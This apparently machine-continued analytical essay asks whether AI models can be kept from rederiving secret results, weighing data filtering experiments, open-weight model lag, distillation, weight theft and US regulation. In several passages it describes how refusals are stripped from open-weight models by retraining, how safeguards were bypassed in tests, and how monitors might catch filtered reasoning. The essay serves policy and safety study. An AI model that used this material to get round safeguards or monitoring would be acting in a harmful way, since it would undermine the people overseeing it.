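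The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and a large order for one unusual substance might matter more than the number of experiments. But when AI cuts the number of experiments, it makes containment harder by shortening the delay and removing most of the chances for somebody to notice. Beginners' mistakes have helped containment, because a person who fails 20 times has to buy 20 sets of supplies. Better advice prevents those mistakes, which leaves fewer purchases to notice.

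### Which barriers are likely to last?

Hands-on skill seems least likely to remain a barrier for procedures that one person or a small group can carry out. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of that barrier. Models now give better advice each year, and every skill that a robot acquires becomes a file that people can copy. The knowledge that thousands of people at Los Alamos shared should remain a barrier for longer, since no participant in these trials had to build or run an organization. Even so, a determined state can rebuild that knowledge with years of effort.

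The need for experiments is harder to remove, because if public knowledge leaves ten bits of a secret undecided, no one can settle them by reasoning alone. But the experiment has to be done only once. After the first outsider publishes the measurement, everyone else can get the result by derivation. Unless guardians can stop every such publication, they can't count on the need for experiments to protect a secret forever. It can still delay outsiders, and give guardians warning if anyone is watching.

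Materials and equipment are the best candidates for a lasting barrier, because information alone can't supply a scarce substance or a factory, but their effectiveness depends on what the result requires. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast nuclear threats, which governments can limit by controlling fissile material, with biological ones, for which much of the equipment is common. A scarce ingredient also protects only the routes that need it, and an AI system that can search for other routes with little effort may find one that uses something easier to buy.

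## Can a model be kept from working out what was removed from its training?

Guardians can also try to limit the AI systems that outsiders use. A *restricted model* is one that its developer deliberately builds or deploys so that it lacks, or will not use, certain dangerous knowledge or abilities. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove these refusals. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the material at all.

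A well-kept secret isn't in the training data, so a developer can't filter it out. To stop a model from rederiving the secret, the developer would have to remove the knowledge the model would reason from. Filtering experiments have mostly tried to remove published facts, which is easier.

### How filtering works

Suppose that a developer wants a model that doesn't know that the prime numbers go on forever. Filtering takes four steps:

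1. A program goes through the training data and marks each document, or each token, that concerns the theorem.
2. The developer removes the marked text or replaces it with something harmless, such as other writing about arithmetic.
3. The developer trains a new model from scratch, because an existing one may already have learned the theorem.
4. Testers ask the model about the theorem, which it should not know, and about neighboring subjects such as division, which it should.

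The model could do well on this test and still work out the proof when someone asks whether there are infinitely many primes. The proof needs only two facts about divisibility, and a model that lacked them would be bad at arithmetic. To filter out a result that a model can derive, a developer has to remove so much of the surrounding knowledge that the model can no longer derive it from what remains.

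### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They measured this knowledge with questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set. One version removed every flagged document, while in another a small language model rechecked some of them and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

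Many questions in the standard test were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a version of the test in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and their general knowledge did not decline overall.

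The researchers then retrained the models on the removed subject, as someone who had downloaded them could. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still performed worse on it than a model trained on unfiltered data. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. This is strong evidence that, for open-weight models, leaving material out of the training data works better than training a model not to mention it. But each retraining run took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could continue for much longer.

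Filtering the training data gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. A second defense, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, largely prevented this. None of the defenses worked when the researchers retrained the models and also gave them the text.

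That test is only weakly related to rederivation, because the abstracts contained the answers. Someone trying to recover a secret could give the model the knowledge needed to derive it, but not the secret itself. The models were also too weak to derive much, whatever they had read. O'Brien and colleagues stopped the basic training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard questions right, and did not train the models to hold a conversation.

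The researchers also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to further reduce the models' knowledge of it. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, possibly because even false text about biology made them more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that judges whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document, and a model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from the little French quoted in some of its English training documents.

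Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve the neighboring subject of biology. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

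The factor grew with model size across models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If it kept growing, filtering would be extremely effective on the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from examples that a search tool finds for it. Some examples will slip through, since their best labeling program disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. Even small increases in errors made filtering much less effective.

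The factor of 7,000 also measures how well a model predicts medical writing, which depends heavily on knowing vocabulary and facts. It doesn't measure how well a model could reason to a medical conclusion from the biology and chemistry it still knows. A model with 1.8 billion parameters can't do much of this reasoning, but a far larger one might.

Filtering had a smaller effect in an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. The test could not have shown a large drop, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7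 points above guessing.

A related method, selective gradient masking, is meant to tolerate labeling errors. During training, text labeled as dangerous changes only a reserved part of the model's weights, which the developer later deletes. Researchers tested the method by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a standard method of making a trained model forget.

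### Paris from distances alone

Even a perfect filter for explicit statements would leave indirect evidence behind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single document in its training data contains. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements giving the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337."

One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third normally rules out one of them. Together, the distances were enough to locate the place, even though the researchers had added a little noise and used only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked, the models could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a common food there, without having any of the distances in the prompt or writing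 out any reasoning.

In other tasks, models inferred how biased a coin was from individual tosses and worked out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. The models were unreliable, particularly the smaller ones on complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

The models in *Connecting the Dots* had already learned a great deal about Paris, however, and only had to work out that the new label referred to it. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris from the original training data, the models could still have used the distances to work out that the label referred to a spot in northern France, but they couldn't have derived the city's name or what people eat there.

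Later work found that this kind of inference was still inconsistent. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots, then showed it replies typical of one and asked it to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could name the one that always replied in German, but mostly failed to name the one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that preferred words beginning with vowels. These failures should give guardians little reassurance, because current reasoning models can work through the evidence in writing, one step at a time.

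### Removing the hacking lessons

In October 2026, Moonshot AI filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release. The model has about three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cyberattack-related text from the training data and cyberattack-related tasks from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what works. Moonshot kept general programming in both.

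Moonshot tested its models on finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removals reduced the new model's gain by about a sixth, or 9.5 of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained. When scores are near 100 percent, a small drop can mean a large rise in failures, and here the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. Still, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, even though Moonshot had tried to remove the material that teaches hacking.

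The filter may have missed relevant material, and the model may have learned some of the skill before the filtering began, which could explain why so much of it remained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on K3's existing base and removed data only from later stages, so this was not a test of training from scratch.

Skill at hacking may largely follow from skill at programming. Finding a flaw requires understanding how a program works and noticing where it does something its programmers didn't intend, and fixing an ordinary bug takes much the same skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. But programming skill comes from an enormous amount of ordinary code, and few people would want a model trained without it.

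We can't tell from Moonshot's scores how much each explanation contributes. K3's low score may also be a misleading baseline. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on an Anthropic model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that those outputs would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, K3 was weak at hacking partly because its training included little of it, and its successor overcame most of that weakness even though Moonshot deliberately left hacking out of the later training.

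Outside testing also found that the released model was highly capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on three new simulated networks. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. This put the filtered model about four months behind Mythos 5, at the low end of the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking that AISI had estimated in July for the best open-weight models. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," and the model may well have met it.

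Moonshot's test is closer to rederivation than exam questions are, because the model had to produce a working attack rather than pick the right answer. But the model received the program's source code and a short hint, so most of the search had already been done.

### Does a strong reasoner need what was removed?

Jerry Wei, a researcher at Anthropic, expects filtering to become less useful as AI systems rely less on what they learned in training and more on tools that let them do their own research. In a comment discussed online in 2026, he wrote that filtering had not given "enough assurance against misuse."

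One participant restated Wei's argument with an imaginary filter that removes all the dangerous knowledge, leaves all the harmless knowledge and can't be undone by retraining. A model with a search tool could still look up what it lacked and reason from there. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to do it or monitor its use. But if either of those worked, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

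Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people should see more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. O'Brien asked whether Wei's colleagues had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how careful their filter was, and whether they had tested textbook questions or the kind of work experts do. O'Brien also stressed that much depends on who runs the model. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a stranger's computer, so keeping knowledge out of the weights is one of the few protections a developer can give it.

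O'Brien is right that filtering is more valuable where monitoring is impossible. But anyone can give an open-weight model a search tool, so Wei's objection applies there too when the missing material is easy to find. As *Deep Ignorance* notes, the user could then have found the material without the model. Filtering still helps against people who wouldn't know what to look for or couldn't understand what they found.

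For models that companies do monitor, filtering the training data and monitoring the reasoning can strengthen each other even if both are imperfect. The argument from a perfect filter does not account for this. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model has to reason at length about things an unfiltered model already knows, which gives a monitor more to examine. Suppose a monitor has a 10 percent chance of noticing a problem on any one page of reasoning. If the model needs 20 pages, and each page gives an independent chance, the monitor will catch the problem 88 percent of the time.

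A search tool can find the published hazards that this debate was mostly about, but it can't find a result that nobody has released. It can find only the prerequisites, and the model has to derive the result from them. First Proof has in a sense already tested whether models can do this, because its unpublished proofs were as absent from the models' training as a perfect filter could have made them. The best system still recovered nearly all of the third batch. Removing only the result is therefore not enough to stop a strong system from rederiving it when somebody asks the right question.

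First Proof didn't test what would happen if a developer also removed the surrounding mathematics. The vintage models come closer, since their training data leaves out everything written after 1930, but they are too weak for us to learn much from them. None of the filtering experiments described here removed a result and its prerequisites from the training data of a model as strong as those in First Proof, then measured whether the model could rederive the result. Such a test should be run with and without a search tool, to separate what the model can work out from what it can look up.

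### Can filtering spare useful science?

The more material related to a result a developer removes, the more useful knowledge the model loses. Early experiments are fairly encouraging about how much a model loses to a narrow filter. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine slightly weakened the model's knowledge of biology and did not affect the more distant sciences. Anthropic's Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien reported that, in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the removed documents with extra text on general biology prevented most of the loss.

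These tests mostly covered school and college subjects. A scientist working on a vaccine may need the specialized knowledge that a filter removes, and a test of college biology wouldn't reveal the loss. O'Brien suggested that a company could train one filtered model for more than 99 percent of its users, then continue training a copy on the removed material for registered scientists. The scientists would keep the benefits, but the company would have to guard the second model's weights and decide whom to trust with it.

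Another commenter on *Deep Ignorance* doubted that any filter could be both narrow and effective against a good reasoner. A model that doesn't recognize the name of a dangerous thing might still be able to design it from a description of what it should do. To prevent that, the commenter argued, a developer would have to remove whole sciences from the training data or make the model worse at reasoning. The commenter is probably right about derivation-bound results, at least once models reason well enough, but is too pessimistic about data-bound ones.

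Guardians of a secret also have a problem that didn't arise in these experiments, where everybody knew what to remove. A developer can't remove the prerequisites of a result without knowing what they are. If the guardians supply a list, anyone who obtains it learns where to look, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. If the guardians say nothing, the developer has to remove entire fields, including mostly material unrelated to the secret. Even then, a model with a search tool can read about those fields as long as the papers stay public, and other developers may not filter at all.

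## Do restricted models help if one developer does not restrict?

If a developer builds a model that can't or won't rederive a secret, anyone who wants the secret can switch to another developer's model. The value of the restriction therefore depends on what other developers do.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave economists a way to describe situations like this, in which several people contribute to a shared good, such as safety from floods. Economists had usually assumed that the total amount of the good is the sum of the contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways.

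| Structure | Amount everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Neighbors give money for a park |
| Weakest link | The smallest *x* | Farmers each build the dike along their own stretch of coast |
| Best shot | The largest *x* | Laboratories look for a vaccine |

In the dike example, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch and floods everyone's land, so building the other stretches higher achieves nothing. Containment through restricted models works in much the same way. If 19 developers restrict their models perfectly and the twentieth does not restrict its model at all, people can use that model to rederive the result and publish it. People trying to rederive the result have a best-shot problem, since they need only one model that works.

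Suppose that 20 developers can build a capable enough model, and that each has a 98 percent chance of keeping its restriction in place through a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, over one year and 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2 percent, over ten years. Raising the ten-year chance to 90 percent would require each developer to fail no more than about once in 1,900 years on average.

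Developers might not fail independently, which would raise the chance that the restrictions last. If all 20 followed the same rules and either held or failed together, the chance of lasting ten years would be 82 percent. That figure is too optimistic because the developers work in several countries under different laws.

People seem to cooperate better in weakest-link situations than in others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments confirming the theoretical prediction that people leave the work to others least often when the smallest contribution determines the outcome and most often when the largest does. A developer that knows its own lapse would reveal the result can't rely on the others to make up for it. This incentive disappears once one developer has no restriction at all. The other 19 would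 then bear the burden of restrictions that no longer keep the result secret.

### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer may drop a restriction because it thinks an unrestricted model would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each person acts on their own judgment, the group will take the step more often than it should, because one person who overestimates its value is enough. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

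Suppose releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly releasing it. If 20 developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases it is 97 percent.

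Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer could likewise ask why nobody else has released such a model. Bostrom and colleagues argue for a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer somewhat to the rest of the group.

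An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting without everyone's consent usually turns out well. That is plausible for most inventions, since people can abandon a bad one, but a developer can't take back a model that strangers have downloaded. The assumption of pure altruism is also generous, because developers want customers and prestige too, which gives them more reasons to release.

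### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if the weakest-link argument is right, restrictions can still delay outsiders. If only the best models can derive a result, and all of them have effective restrictions, the result is safe until a less restricted model catches up. Let *F* be the date when the best models become able to derive the result, and *L* the time unrestricted models take to catch up. Outsiders can then derive it from about *F* + *L*. If *F* is January 2027 and *L* is four months, they can do so from May 2027, even if the leading developers' restrictions never fail.

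Open-weight models are the obvious ones to watch because anyone can remove their safeguards. Researchers usually measure their lag by finding when a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, first reached the same test score. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

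| Source | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
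| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

According to Raschka, a closed model had reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot's model came out with open weights on November 4. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so Raschka puts the lag at 93 days as of December 3. It will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Other major open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out.

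The private benchmarks are probably the best guide for a guardian, because developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. Neither can happen with a secret result. First Proof's open-weight entrant lagged by a similar amount, so the lag for difficult derivations may be closer to nine months than to the two or three that Raschka found.

It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models partly caught up there. But Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

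These figures all count from the day a closed model is released to the public. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company warned guardians as soon as an unreleased model could derive their result, the guardians would have more time than the table shows.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can shorten the lag through *distillation*, in which they send a strong "teacher" model many questions, keep the good answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train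 a model from Alibaba.

A student model doesn't automatically inherit the restrictions of the teacher model it is distilled from. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models can lose the original's safeguards, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*. Even if the teacher refuses to discuss a dangerous subject, its answers on harmless subjects contain a great deal of good reasoning, and rederivation depends on general reasoning.

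People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement," CyberScoop reported. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had also found ways to cut the cost of a central step in their models' calculations about tenfold. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

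The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the dispute. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy organization, collects Anthropic's counts of suspicious exchanges with its Claude models: at least 28.8 million by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Moonshot had the best open-weight model in December, but Alibaba should have been well ahead if the number of exchanges largely determined how good a model became. This is only weak evidence against the agencies' view, because the counts cover different periods and a few well-chosen questions may improve a model more than millions of careless ones. SCSP itself says the narrowing gap doesn't establish its cause.

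The answer matters for containment because it determines whether American companies can lengthen the lag. If distillation is the main cause, they could lengthen it by detecting and blocking distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios expects better detection to hurt companies that rely on distillation. Companies would have to block it very quickly, since MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If the main cause is better engineering, blocking distillation won't help much.

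### Theft and release

Stealing a model's weights reduces the lag to zero, because the thief gets the model itself instead of a student model that copies it imperfectly. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion parameters take up about three terabytes, small enough to carry on a single hard drive.

There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights. Axios mentions a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but trade secrets can help a rival without including any weights. A closer example is from 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and somebody posted them for anyone to download about a week later. A thief who wanted to use a model to find secrets would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases doesn't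 tell us much.

A developer loses all control over what people do with its model if someone steals it or the developer deliberately releases it. Refusals then give little protection, though data filtering still gives some. According to AISI, only a developer that controls access can monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model.

A released model can also become more capable later if somebody builds a harness like ProofCouncil around it. A model that fails to derive a result in a test on release day might therefore derive it a year later with a better harness.

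### Is it enough that only a few companies can do it?

Training the best models is very expensive, so there may be far fewer than 20 relevant developers. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts 74 percent of the world's computing power in the United States. If only three developers mattered, each with the same 98 percent chance of continuing to restrict its models for a year, the chance that all three would do so for ten years would be 55 percent. That is much higher than the 2 percent for 20 developers, but still far from permanent containment.

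However, catching up takes much less computing than being first. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing. If three companies can derive a result this year, ten may be able to derive it next year.

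Using an open-weight model is cheaper still. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

Restrictions can still give defenders time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, say that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after the announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of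 the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may have an interest in this result, but AISI also met little resistance from safeguards in its own tests of two earlier open-weight models.

Five months was long enough to find thousands of software flaws because people already knew how to fix such flaws. The same lag would be much less useful against a danger with no known defense. If a defense takes ten years on average to develop and is equally likely to arrive at any time, the chance that it arrives within five months is about 4 percent.

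Restrictions also deter casual misuse. Someone with a passing wish to do harm may give up when a popular chatbot refuses, and may not know how to run a large open-weight model. In Hirshleifer's terms, harm from casual misuse is closer to a sum than to a weakest link, since each developer that restricts its model stops some would-be misusers. If 95 out of 100 such people give up, the restrictions have helped. But they protect a secret only until one of the other five finds the result and publishes it, after which the 95 can read it.

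### What do the current rules require?

Governments could try to make every important developer keep its restrictions. By December 2026, the United States had one set of voluntary commitments for AI companies and several state laws, but these mostly require developers to have and disclose safety procedures.

The voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws.

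| Rule | What large developers have to do | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
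| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

California's law comes closest to dealing with dangerous knowledge. Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law exempts information that people can already get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models, so a secret that a model rederived would not be exempt. Developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But the law doesn't require them to remove any particular knowledge from a model, and it doesn't forbid them to publish the weights.

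Frameworks and audits also work badly for secrets. A company can publish a plan for testing whether its model helps with known kinds of weapon, but it can't name a secret result there without giving everyone an existence hint. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check whether the model can derive it.

The rules also leave out some of the most important developers. New York's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could release a capable model without meeting them. The six companies in the accord do not include Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. In a passage about open models, Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

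In the example with 20 developers, suppose the accord worked so well that its six companies never failed again. The other 14 would still each have a 98 percent chance of holding out through any given year, and the chance that all 14 lasted ten years would be about 6 percent.

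## Would withholding the underlying science make rederivation harder?

If outsiders can derive a secret from published findings, its guardians could try withholding those findings too. This would reach further than data filtering, which keeps prerequisites out of one model's training. An unpublished finding is missing from every model and search engine, so withholding it would work even against developers who don't restrict their models, but the hard part is knowing which findings to withhold.

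### Two ways to measure a mountain

Findings can be drawn as points in a graph, with arrows running from groups of findings to whatever follows from them. A route to the secret is a chain of arrows that starts from public findings. To contain the secret, guardians have to withhold at least one finding from every route.

Suppose the secret is the height of a mountain, and surveyors have published the angle to the summit, 11.3 degrees, from a beach 5 kilometers away. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can multiply 5,000 meters by the tangent of 11.3 degrees and get about 1,000 meters. Withholding the angle would make this calculation impossible.

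But a weather station on the summit also publishes the air pressure, which falls with height in a known way:

*h* ≈ 8,400 × ln(*p*₀/*p*) meters

With a pressure *p*₀ of 1,013 hectopascals on the beach and *p* of 899 at the summit, the height is again about 1,000 meters. So the guardians have to block this calculation too. They can hardly withhold the formula, which is in textbooks, but they can withhold the summit pressure.

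Now suppose that a cook at the summit hut has mentioned online that water boils there at just under 97 degrees Celsius. A reader can use published tables to find the pressure at which water boils at that temperature, and then calculate the height from the pressure. The guardians hid two findings, which inconvenienced weather forecasters, but anyone can still work out the height because the guardians overlooked the cook's post.

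If guardians have a 95 percent chance of finding and blocking each route, independently of the others, they have a 90 percent chance of blocking both routes if there are two, but only a 36 percent chance of blocking all of them if there are 20.

Withholding the underlying science gets harder as reasoners improve. The cook's remark only helps a reader who can take two steps, from temperature to pressure and from pressure to height. Suppose there are two ways to derive the secret and two ways to derive each finding the guardians withhold, and none of these derivations share a finding. If the reasoner can take one step, the guardians have to withhold three things: the secret and one finding for each way of deriving it. If it can take two steps, they have to withhold seven, and if it can take ten, 2,047. Real derivations share findings, which lowers the number, but a better reasoner may also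 see more than two ways to derive each finding.

The growth stops at any withheld finding that is data-bound, since no number of reasoning steps can replace the missing measurement.

Galison describes a similar growth in official secrecy. Officials who want to keep a subject fully secret are "drawn ever outwards" until they remove whole fields from public view.

### Removing everything that leads to a result

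Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a test that could show how much guardians would have to withhold. A tester picks a result and lists its *forget-closure*, which contains every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate findings that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning that would reconstruct it. The tester makes a trained model forget all of this, gives it a permitted set of axioms and tools, and asks it to derive the result again. The tester then checks the answer with a proof checker or hidden test cases, and also checks that the model has really forgotten the material and hasn't lost unrelated abilities.

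Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem or a well-known algorithm for searching text, but has not run the test. The proposal's definition also has a gap. A model can pass only if the permitted axioms imply the result, but a strict reading of the forget-closure would remove those axioms because they lead to the result. The tester therefore has to decide how far back to remove knowledge, and guardians face the same decision when choosing what science to withhold.

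It is easy to withhold too little of the underlying science. Yang cites studies in which models reconstructed facts through other chains of reasoning even after researchers had removed intermediate steps.

Whether withholding works as a long-term policy depends on how many findings must be removed before a model can no longer rederive a result, and how much that number grows for the next model. If removing 20 findings stopped one model but stopping its successor took 2,000, withholding would be a poor long-term policy. Yang's test could measure this if forgetting worked reliably, but at present a little retraining can often bring forgotten material back.

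### Secret from birth

Governments have already tried to control conclusions that people reach from public information. Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, however, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how. Galison notes that, strictly speaking, someone who writes down a new idea for a weapon is not allowed to possess the page.

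Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that people who communicate such information can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had based it on interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article presented concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." A federal judge issued a preliminary order against publication.

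That September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information. Charles Hansen, the computer programmer who wrote it, had also studied public sources. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The order had blocked the article for about six months. By going to court, the government had also confirmed that the article contained something worth hiding.

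The government's argument resembles the *mosaic theory*, under which officials withhold harmless items because somebody could combine them into something harmful. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the CIA withhold innocuous-looking details that might reveal the identity of its sources. Officials have treated technical facts similarly. According to Galison, they kept the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably because it would have revealed something about how the government made the uranium.

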